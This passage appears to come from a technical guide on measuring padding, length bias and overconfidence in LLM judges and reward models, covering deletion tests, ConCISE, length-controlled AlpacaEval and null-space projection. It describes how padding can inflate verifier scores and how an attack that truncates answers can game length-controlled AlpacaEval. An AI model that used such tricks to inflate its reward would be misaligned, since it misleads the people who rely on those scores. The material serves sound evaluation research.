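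Zhang and colleagues then examined uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with answer length in all of them. For the three open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it writes. For the closed model they measured how much its sampled answers differed from one another. These results are correlations, and a hard question could increase both uncertainty and length without either causing the other.

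Later studies confirm that wrong answers tend to be longer, but they differ on how reliably length indicates an error. Most of them measure the length of the model's written reasoning, either alone or together with its final answer.

- *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often did as well as more complex methods of detecting invented facts.
- In *U-Space* (2026), wrong reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as correct reasoning by median, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single example.
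- In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length separated right from wrong answers well on a set of mathematics problems. The AUC, the chance that the signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models. It fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when the researchers applied the same signal to a different benchmark.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports the explanation based on difficulty. In ordinary samples from one Qwen model, length correlated with accuracy at −0.252, but the correlation nearly vanished when the researchers compared only reasoning that followed the same plan. Long reasoning was mostly a sign of a harder attempt, and the extra words themselves did little harm to accuracy.

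The fairest approach is therefore to compare a response's length with the same model's usual length on the same question. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, recommends this comparison as an easily computed sign that a model lacks evidence. It also warns against shortening every response. When the models received all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% for the shortest fifth of responses to 58.9% for the middle fifth, then fell to 40.8% for the longest. A response that is longer than usual is worth checking for errors, but judging whether it is padded requires examining its content.

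### Repetition and compressibility

The simplest check of content looks for repeated phrases. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses a repeat score based on n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words or punctuation marks:

repetition-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams).

The repeat score is the larger of repetition-2 and repetition-3. The phrase "Sydney wanted to be the capital, and Melbourne wanted to be the capital too" has 14 two-word runs, counting the comma as a word, and 10 of them are distinct, so repetition-2 is 0.29. Repetition-3 is 0.23, so the repeat score is 0.29.

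This check misses padding that repeats a point in different words. "The capital of Australia is Canberra. In summary, Canberra is Australia's capital city" has a repeat score of 0, although the second sentence adds nothing. The check also misses vague padding. "Many factors shaped this decision. Opinions differed at the time, and each side had its reasons." also scores 0, although it gives no reason for choosing Canberra.

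A file-compression program such as gzip detects repetition across a whole text. The usual measure is

compression ratio = compressed size ÷ original size,

and a low ratio means that the text is predictable from its own contents. But repetition isn't the only cause of a low ratio. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026), which used compression to check a separate measure of copied text, notes that the two should diverge where text is predictable for other reasons. A correct list of similar commands might compress as well as a rambling paragraph.

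The ratio also changes with length, so *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) compared only documents of similar length. It found that text from language models compressed more than human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found the reverse on other texts, with average gzip ratios of 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. No single threshold could suit both collections, so a developer would have to set one using sound answers of the same kind and similar length. Very short answers contain too little text for this method.

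### Relevant claims per hundred words

Vague text and irrelevant facts become visible when someone counts what the answer actually contributes:

claim density = 100 × number of distinct relevant claims ÷ number of words.

The vague passage about Canberra has a density of zero for the question "Why isn't Sydney the capital?" Repeating a claim adds words but no distinct claim, even if the wording changes. But density alone favours answers that are too short. The answer "Canberra" makes one claim in one word but doesn't explain why Sydney isn't the capital, so the checker must also confirm that the answer covers every part of the question.

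Programs can automate part of the count. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), a study of low-quality machine writing, uses idea density, the number of propositions in a text relative to its length. This may reveal empty prose, but it doesn't detect irrelevant facts, because they also count as propositions. The researchers relied on human judgement of relevance where they could, citing earlier evidence that GPT-4o was not a dependable substitute.

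*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) takes a more automatic approach, scoring how much relevant new content a response adds by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. To test whether the score simply rewarded length, the researchers added three kinds of text to existing responses. Repeated content from the response itself and text from answers to unrelated prompts barely changed the score. New, relevant text from other answers to the same prompt raised it much more.

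This helps guard against filler and repetition, but text can be new and on topic without being needed. A paragraph on Canberra's history might raise the score even if the user asked only for the name of Australia's capital. Deciding what the question needs is the hardest part of the count. Two careful people may also divide the same sentence into different numbers of claims, so densities are comparable only if the same rules apply to every answer.

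### The deletion test

The measures so far can show that an answer contains padding, but not whether the padding affected its score. The deletion test checks this by removing the padding and scoring the answer again.

1. List the answer's separate claims, including any conditions or doubts attached to them, and mark the ones the question needs. Do this without looking at the score.
2. Shorten the answer by deleting everything else. Keep the original wording where possible.
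3. Check that every marked claim survives with its numbers, conditions and level of confidence intact, and that the shortened text contains no new claims. Restore anything that is missing and check again.
4. Score both versions with the same verifier and the same settings. If the scores vary between runs, average several.
5. Calculate payment for removable text = score of the original − score of the shortened version.

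Suppose a 300-word answer makes six claims, four of which the question needs. The shortened version keeps those four in 110 words.

| | Original | Shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 300 | 110 |
| Claims | 6 | 4 |
| Relevant claims | 4 | 4 |
| Relevant claims per hundred words | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Score out of 10 | 8 | 6 |

The original answer scored 8 and the shortened version scored 6, so the 190 words of padding raised the score by two points. A competing answer without padding that scored 7 would lose to the original but beat the shortened version, so those two points would determine which answer the user receives. If the shortened version had also scored 8, the padding would have had no effect on the score. A score of 9 would have meant that the verifier penalized the padding.

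Deleting the filler first and the irrelevant claims second shows how much each added to the verifier's score. Suppose a version with all six claims but no filler has 170 words and scores 7. Then one of the two points came from the filler and the other from the two irrelevant claims. The second stage exposes surplus reasons or citations in a compact answer, where deleting them may remove only a dozen words.

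Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, so the test needs the same kind of control as matched pairs. If the same model rewrites the original at full length and that version scores 7.5, only 1.5 points of the drop are due to the missing text. Deleting sentences instead of rewriting avoids most of this problem, although it can leave awkward transitions that also lower the score.

The result applies only to this answer and this verifier. It also depends on the judgement in the first step that the two deleted claims were not useful. If they were useful, the verifier was right to reward them.

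### ConCISE

The shortening part of the test can run without a person. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, have a language model produce three shorter versions of an answer: a summary in new words, a selection of its most relevant sentences, and a pruned text without the non-essential words. The score averages the share of the original length that remains:

ConCISE = (summary length + selection length + pruned length) ÷ (3 × answer length).

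If a 300-word answer yields versions of 90, 150 and 110 words, the score is 350 ÷ 900 = 0.39. A score near 1 means there was little to remove. The paper describes the lengths in its formula as differences from the original, which would make the score the share of words removed. But it also reports that the score rises with people's ratings of conciseness, which fits a score measuring the share kept. Testing the metric on a few obvious cases before using it would confirm which direction the score runs.

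A second prompt has a model check whether each short version keeps the original meaning and all named entities, such as dates and places. The published formula doesn't use the result of this check, so a developer has to decide what to do with versions that fail.

To test the metric, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a padded version of each, adding filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people rated the answers for conciseness and chose the more concise answer in each pair. The metric's rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.473 to 0.628, depending on which of four language models shortened the answers. It matched the raters' choices in 90% to 94% of the pairs.

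In the ConCISE results, GPT-4o's conciseness ratings from 0 to 10 gave a correlation of −0.108, and its choices between two answers matched people's only 39% of the time. The rating prompt contained the answer but not the question, so the model had no information about how much detail was necessary. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem with a scale on which 2 is the right amount of detail for the specific question, 0 is far too little and 4 is far too much. The ConCISE results don't show that such a scale would fail.

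These results also don't show that the metric is better than counting words. The instructions required the padded versions to be notably longer, so a word count might have identified many of them, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also didn't test padding made up of new but irrelevant facts.

That omission matters because ConCISE uses the original answer as its standard, as Borisov and colleagues point out. In the 300-word example, dropping the two irrelevant claims would change the answer's meaning, so the shortened version should fail the second check. The deletion test instead keeps what is needed to answer the question. ConCISE also doesn't score the shorter versions with a verifier, so it can't show whether the padding raised the answer's score. Ghafari and colleagues, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, acknowledge that material such as regulatory disclosures in finance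 may look redundant but still be essential.

### When shortening removes too much

Both methods fail if the shortened text loses something important. In *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 shortened texts far more than a standard compression program did, but it discarded key information to do so. Newer systems can have a similar problem. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) presents MinimalLM, which stops a model once its answer is structurally complete. MinimalLM reduced token counts by 47.6% across three open models without leaving answers visibly cut off. But the paper distinguishes structural completeness from full coverage, and an answer that looks finished may still omit part of what the user asked for.

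Qualifications are especially easy to delete by mistake because they are short and look optional. Suppose "The treatment helps most adults with mild asthma" becomes "The treatment helps adults with asthma". Every named entity is still there, but the claim is much broader. If the score falls, the verifier may have penalized this error, and the deletion test would wrongly count the drop as lost reward for padding. The third step therefore has to compare conditions and quantities as well as topics.

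Removing a hedge can cause the opposite mistake. A model may delete "I think" when shortening an answer, and many verifiers give higher scores to answers without hedges. If the padding had added two points and removing the hedge adds half a point, the shortened version scores only 1.5 points lower, which understates the padding's effect. Keeping hedges in the shortened version prevents this, even if they look like filler.

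### Comparing independent answers

Another approach needs no list of claims. Two people who summarize the same article independently should mention some of the same facts, while empty phrases shouldn't reveal which article they read. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, turn this into a measure by asking a language model whether two responses appear to come from the same source. They estimate the shared information as

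TVD-MI = share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1.

The name stands for mutual information based on total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model recognises 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the different-source pairs, the estimate is 0.7, compared with 0 for guessing.

The measure is appealing in theory because of the data-processing inequality. Someone who alters a response without consulting the source again can't increase the information it shares with an independent response. Distorting or deleting facts should therefore never raise the true value, although it may still raise the model's estimate of it.

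Robertson and Koyejo preregistered a test, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In the test, GPT-4o-mini wrote translations, news summaries and peer reviews under about 30 different instructions for each kind of task.

| Group | Examples of instructions | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Be accurate, objective or comprehensive | Good faith |
| Style | Write academically, poetically or bureaucratically | Good faith |
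| Strategic | Alter facts, omit unwelcome ones, misattribute quotations, hint at a conspiracy | Problematic |
| Low effort | Write a generic summary, fill in a template, use bullet points of five words or fewer | Problematic |

The problematic instructions don't include padding, so the main results are about distorted and thin answers. Some wordy styles, such as bureaucratic language, count as good faith because they are meant to preserve the information.

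The average scores of the two sides differed greatly in all ten datasets, with a mean Cohen's d of 5.20. Judging single answers was much harder. Here the AUC is the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair containing one faithful and one problematic response. It was 0.70 to 0.77 for the nine translation and summary datasets and 0.54 for peer reviews. Guessing would give 0.5, and at 0.75 the measure gets a quarter of these comparisons wrong. An LLM judge that saw the source material did worse on nine of the ten datasets, averaging 0.66 compared with 0.73. The single-answer analysis wasn't in the original plan; Robertson and Koyejo added it when they expanded the study from three datasets to ten and merged four categories into two.

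They tested one kind of padding separately, by adding a fixed string of characters to summaries of Reddit posts. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.759. This suggests that crude, meaningless additions have little effect on the comparison, but fluent filler might still affect it.

The measure may also favour answers that mention more. On one set of news articles, summaries written by people averaged 43 words and scored 0.636, while faithful machine summaries averaged 106 words and scored 0.702. Summaries that hinted at conspiracies scored 0.623, only slightly below the human ones. Robertson and Koyejo report only weak correlations between score and length, below 0.4, so length explains at most part of the difference.

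They acknowledge the most important gap for padding, which is that they didn't test answers stuffed with as many details from the source as possible. Such answers could share more information with other answers while being less useful to a reader. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because a stuffed answer adds new details from the source instead of altering what it already contains. An answer that listed every fact in an article might score as especially informative, and identifying the surplus would require judging what the question needs.

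## Allowing for answers that need their length

Some questions need long answers, so a verifier that penalises length itself will also penalise good answers. Explaining how Canberra became Australia's capital, for example, takes several sentences. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones when the event called for them.

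Longer solutions are sometimes right more often. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 small scoring programs and used each to train a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The most successful program gave 3 points for reasoning with three or more lines, 2 for two lines and 1 for a single line, whatever the lines contained. Three other programs ran alongside it to check the answer and its format.

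Rewarding a model for writing more lines can encourage padding, so the researchers audited the trained model's answers to 1,319 test problems. Correct solutions averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and the correct solutions also had a higher density of arithmetic steps (0.63 compared with 0.51). If the bonus had led the model to add empty lines, right and wrong solutions would probably have had similar numbers of lines. The bonus also stopped growing at three lines, so writing six didn't increase it. The audit doesn't prove that every line was necessary, but a detector that flagged long solutions would probably have flagged a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones.

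Wrong answers were longer than right ones in several studies described earlier, but in some settings the two are almost the same length. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. When the models worked unaided, the median length was 280 tokens for right answers and 256 for wrong ones. When they received a report of relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. The evidence raised the average share of models that answered correctly from 0.74 to 0.81 and more than doubled the median length of the answers, but within either condition length was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

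### How many flags are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate padding detector can be wrong about half of the answers it flags. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are padded, and that the detector flags 90% of the padded answers and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 90 padded answers and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so half of its 180 flags are false alarms. In general,

share of flags that are false alarms = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + db],

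where b is the share of answers that are padded, d is the share of padded answers the detector flags, and f is the share of sound answers it flags. To bring false alarms down to a tenth of all flags, the detector would have to flag only about 1.1% of sound answers. If half of all answers were padded, the original detector would already meet that target. A detector can therefore look reliable on a test set with equal numbers of padded and sound answers and disappoint in use, where padding is rarer.

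A detector that relies partly on length will also flag sound long answers more often than sound short ones. The invented figures below divide the same 1,000 answers by length.

| | Long answers | Short answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Padded and flagged | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Sound | 250 | 650 | 900 |
| Sound and flagged | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 60% | 30% | 50% |

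In this example, 17% of long answers are padded, compared with 7% of short ones, but a flag on a long answer is still more likely to be wrong. A penalty for each flag would reduce the policy's reward on 29% of its sound long answers but only 3% of its sound short ones. Training would then push the policy towards short answers even when the question needs a long one.

### Desirability and information mass

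Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an explanation of why judges favour longer answers. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on features such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which rises as a text adds content that can't be predicted from the rest. A model's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge rates its answer higher in quality than a reference answer.

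Hu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and the altered ones, then judged between them. In the first test, the altered answers had about as much information mass as the reference answers but were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of unrelated details. All five kinds won well under half of their comparisons. Copying an answer three times also lowered its win rate, since the copies made it longer without adding information. In the second test, the researchers asked GPT-4 only for more or less detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

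They also had GPT-4 answer every instruction at five different lengths.

| Words requested | Average words | Information mass per answer | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.51 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.58 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.62 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.63 | 67.0% |

The longest answers had about six times as many words as the shortest but only 26% more information mass. They also won less often than answers in the next-longest band. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent.

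The division helps explain why length bias is hard to remove. A judge that rewards information will usually reward length too, and often it should. But information mass includes facts that nobody asked for. In one example, the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter one, while people preferred the short one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question was simple enough to answer without it.

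### Length-controlled win rates

A statistical correction tries to estimate how a judge would have voted if length had played no part. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a widely known version. They fitted a regression to the judge's existing verdicts:

probability of a win = σ(model term + length term + question term),

length term = φ × tanh[(answer length − reference length) ÷ s].

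Here σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. The model term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model and the reference model. The question term adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the model's wins depend on length. The tanh function levels off for large values, so a thousand extra words count for little more than several hundred.

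After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, leave the other two terms unchanged, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length, without shortening or regrading any answers.

Length control made the score much harder to raise by simply changing the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. With the control, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement, measured across 38 models, fell slightly short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

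The method's weakness is that its regression can't distinguish the effect of length from the effect of something correlated with length. Dubois and colleagues showed this with an attack that cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, and the model's score rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of φ reduced the gain, but the score still reached 12.2%.

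The same confusion can penalise a model whose better answers are longer. Suppose a model wins most often when it explains more, because the explanations help, and the fitted value of φ is 1.1. When an answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term is 1.1 × tanh(1) = 0.84. If the other terms are zero, the predicted win rate is 70%, and setting the length term to zero reduces it to 50%. The reduction is the same whether the extra words were useful explanation or padding.

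Hu and colleagues tested answers of five lengths. Length control lowered the win rate of the longest answers from 67.0% to 36.2%, below the shortest answers' length-controlled rate of 43.8%.

Leaderboards based on human votes now use similar corrections. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control" in August 2024. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which estimates a strength for each model so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one model will beat the other. Style control adds terms for response length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that choosing what to control for is partly a matter of judgement. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

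A correction for loading time is easy to defend because loading faster doesn't make an answer better, but length can be part of what makes an answer good. Someone comparing two models' ranks should also check that both ranks come from the same version of the method, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the method as well as new models.

### Comparing answers of similar length

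Another approach compares answers that really are about the same length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca from the five sets of GPT-4 answers in the table above. If a model's answer is 500 words long, the judge compares it with the reference answer from the 400–600 word band.

To check the method, 25 people who worked in technology or research compared GPT-4's answers with both the usual references and the length-matched ones. GPT-4 had written the answers under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, which Hu and colleagues call "Quality Enhancement", for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives win rates in per cent.

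| Prompt | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

In Hu and colleagues' study, people chose the concise answer over the usual reference only 10.8% of the time, so they generally wanted more than it contained. This fits with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people usually rejected lengthened answers, because those answers were supposed to keep the same content, while Hu and colleagues' longer answers could include more. People in both studies may also have had length biases.

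Hu and colleagues criticise length control because its figure for the third prompt, 49.4%, is far below the 66.7% from human judges. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the judges saw answers of unequal length, while length control estimates the result at equal length. Against the human results with matched references, which are a better standard, length control is 5.6 points too high for the concise answers, 1.9 too low for the detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the third prompt. The third prompt asked for better reasoning as well as more detail, so length control may have treated some of the improvement in reasoning as an effect of length. For concise answers from two other models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, length control was about 18 and 22 points too high.

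With matched references, the judge's win rates were within about one point of people's win rates. This is encouraging, although similar win rates don't show that the judge and the people chose the same answers. The judge, GPT-4, also wrote the references, so a different judge might not agree with people as closely.

Matching lengths removes the advantage an answer gets from extra content, so the third prompt's win rate in human judgments fell from 66.7% to 58.9% once the reference was equally long. This helps show which model makes better use of 500 words, but it is less useful for choosing which answer to send to a user, who might benefit from the extra content. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that rewriting a reference to fit a length band can damage it.

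Length matching is well suited to checking whether a policy has improved or only become wordier. Hu and colleagues examined three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The smallest model's average answer grew from 204 words to 283. Its win rate rose by 4.7 percentage points against the usual references and 3.2 against the length-matched ones. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the smallest model's gain and five-sixths of the largest model's therefore remained after matching. These shares are approximate because the two sets of references gave the models different starting scores, but length did not explain the whole gain.

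Zarei and colleagues used a length limit that cut the longer summary's share of wins from about 74% to 57%. They found that asking models for a length wasn't enough, as the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for one model to 7% for another. They therefore had a program count the words in each draft and give the model the count, the target and the difference, and the model revised the summary until it met the target. Only 4 of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts, and all four were within 17% of it.

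The average length gap between winning and losing summaries shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. One word leaves little room for padding, so the remaining preference for longer summaries probably has more to do with content. The number of revisions was almost unrelated to how strongly the judges preferred a summary, so repeated rewriting probably didn't distort the results. The study compared judges with one another and with themselves, not with people, so it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

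A fixed length limit suits summaries because being short is part of the task. For open questions, the same limit would exclude necessary content from some answers and leave room for padding in others.

### Reward models that penalise long correct answers

Training a reward model to ignore length can make it biased against length. Fein and colleagues tested for this bias in the same five reward models they used in their hedging tests. For each GSM8K problem, they collected a correct solution and a wrong one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model explain each step of the correct solution more fully, which lengthened it to an average of 477 words. A sound reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one as often in its long form as in its short form. The long form may score lower than the short one, as long as the extra words don't cause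 it to score below the wrong solution.

The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher, in per cent, before and after a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
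| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it picked the correct one 83.7% of the time when that one was much longer. The four newer models favor concise answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and only 56.2% when it was verbose. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

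As with the LLM judges from 2026, a test that padded only the wrong answers would have missed this bias.

The correction works inside the reward model. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the verbose correct solutions and those of the concise ones, then took the difference:

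p = (average verbose state − average concise state) ÷ length of that difference.

The result p is a direction, scaled to length 1, along which hidden states tend to move when a solution becomes wordier. Null-space projection removes that component from every new hidden state h before the model calculates its score:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. Setting α to 1, as they did here, removes the component completely.

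For example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the first tracking wordiness and the second tracking correctness, so p = (1, 0). Suppose also that the reward model's score is the second number minus half the first. A long correct solution with state (3, 4) scores 2.5 and loses to a short wrong one with state (0, 3), which scores 3. Projecting out p changes the first state to (0, 4) and leaves the second unchanged, so the correct solution wins 4 to 3. In a real reward model, wordiness and correctness may overlap, so removing one can also remove part of the other.

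Projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, which is the right outcome because it had been selecting the longer text rather than the correct one.

A fairly small model wrote the expanded solutions, so some may contain new errors. Those errors could explain part of the original gap, but if they were the main cause, projection probably wouldn't have closed so much of it. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method requires access to the reward model's internal states, so it can't correct an LLM judge available only through a website or API.

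### Length effects within one question

Whether a length correction works depends partly on which answers it compares. Some questions get both longer answers and higher scores than others, so length and score can be correlated across a dataset even if length doesn't affect the verifier's scores. Suppose two answers to one question have 50 and 100 words and both score 5, while two answers to another have 400 and 450 words and both score 8. Length makes no difference within either question, but it correlates strongly with score across all four answers. A straight-line correction fitted to all four would deduct 0.84 points per hundred words, so the shorter answer to each question would win by 0.42 points even though the verifier scored both equally.

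Best-of-n selection and the group average in GRPO both compare answers to the same question, so the relationship between length and reward within a question matters for both. Fein and colleagues measured it by having each reward model score 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions. They compared null-space projection with an earlier method that estimates the relationship across all questions and subtracts it.

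The earlier method reduced the average size of the correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037, as its designers intended. Within questions, however, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five reward models switched from slightly favouring long answers to favouring short ones. Projection reduced the correlation within questions to 0.04. Fein and colleagues point out that length-controlled AlpacaEval has a similar limitation, because it learns its adjustment across questions. It can still be useful for ranking whole models, but it isn't designed to choose between two answers to one question.

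The difference had a modest effect on GSM8K, where the researchers could check the selected answers. The original reward models chose a correct answer 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 61.2% after the earlier correction and 62.8% after projection. Nearly all of projection's gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models' accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, so removing length bias did little for models that had only a weak length bias within questions.

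On AlpacaEval, answers chosen after projection beat the original choices in four of the five cases and lost in the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, with a win rate of 46.2%. Fein and colleagues used length-controlled win rates, which already adjust for length, so the results are harder to interpret. They also had to find the length direction differently, by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each instruction. Those answers could differ in content as well as wordiness, so projection may have removed some of what made the longer ones better.

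### Deciding whether to penalise a long answer

These results support checking a long answer in stages, with a penalty only at the end.

1. Compare the answer with others to the same question, including some that are known to be sound.
2. List what the longer answer adds. If it covers something the question needs and the shorter answers miss, the extra length is justified to that extent.
3. Apply the deletion test to the rest, and use its result as shown in the table.
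4. If it isn't clear whether the question needs the extra text, ask a person who knows the subject and hasn't seen the verifier's score. Leave the score alone until that person has decided.

| Result | What to do with the score |
|---|---|
| Removing text loses something the question needs | Keep it |
| Some text is unnecessary, but removing it doesn't lower the score | Keep it, since the verifier didn't reward the padding |
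| Some text is unnecessary, and removing it lowers the score | Use the shortened version's score, after allowing for any effect of rewriting |
| Reviewers disagree about what the question needs | Keep it and record the disagreement |

Giving an answer the score of its shortened version removes the credit it gained from padding without also penalizing length. A long answer with one unnecessary paragraph still gets credit for everything else.

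A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example with 1,000 answers, the first detector flagged 90 padded answers and 90 sound ones. If the deletion test confirms 90% of the padded ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the sound ones, 81 padded answers and 9 sound ones remain flagged. False alarms fall from half of the flags to a tenth, but the number of padded answers missed rises from 10 to 19. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both relied on length, they would tend to flag the same sound answers, and the second would help much less.

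Reviewers should also see a random sample of long answers that the detector didn't flag, mixed with the flagged ones. A developer needs that sample to estimate how common padding is and how much of it the detector misses. Calculating the false-alarm rate separately for long answers is useful because the overall rate can hide a high rate among them.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested 50 scoring programs in training. Three of them, including one that scored the length of the model's reasoning, led to F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.17, compared with 0.61 when the model trained only on the answer and format checks. The F1 score here reflects both wrong answers and missing ones. Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct. A developer can reduce this risk by penalising padding only in correct answers and by keeping the penalty smaller than the reward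 for correctness. If a correct answer earns 1 and loses at most 0.2 for padding, it still scores well above a wrong one.

However, false alarms can do harm even when the penalty is small, because GRPO can magnify small differences within a group. If all eight answers are correct and one is penalised, its advantage is −2.65 whether it loses 0.2 points or 0.02. When the flag is a mistake, training pushes the policy away from a sound long answer as hard as it would from a padded one, so a doubtful flag shouldn't affect the reward until someone has reviewed it.

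## Finding confidence that the evidence does not support

A detector has to compare how sure an answer sounds with how likely it is to be right. Flagging words such as "definitely" isn't enough, because a confident tone, like a long answer, can be justified.

1. Rate how certain the wording sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, without considering whether the answer is correct.
2. Estimate the chance that the answer is right, using evidence other than its tone.
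3. Subtract the estimated chance from the rating, and flag the answer if the gap is large and positive.

The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Certainty of the wording | Chance of being right | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is definitely Canberra." | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.03 | Pass |
| "The capital is definitely Sydney." | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Flag |
| "The capital is Sydney." | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Flag |
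| "The capital might be Canberra." | 0.40 | 0.98 | −0.58 | No flag, but needlessly doubtful |

A detector that searched for "definitely" would wrongly flag the first answer and miss the third.

### Rating how certain the wording sounds

The easiest way to rate how confident an answer sounds is to count words from a list. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 65 expressions of certainty, such as "undoubtedly", and 70 hedges, such as "I guess". For *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), reviewers labelled 536 terms and judged that 386 made a statement less certain and only 46 made it more certain. A list with so few terms for certainty is better at finding doubt than inflated confidence.

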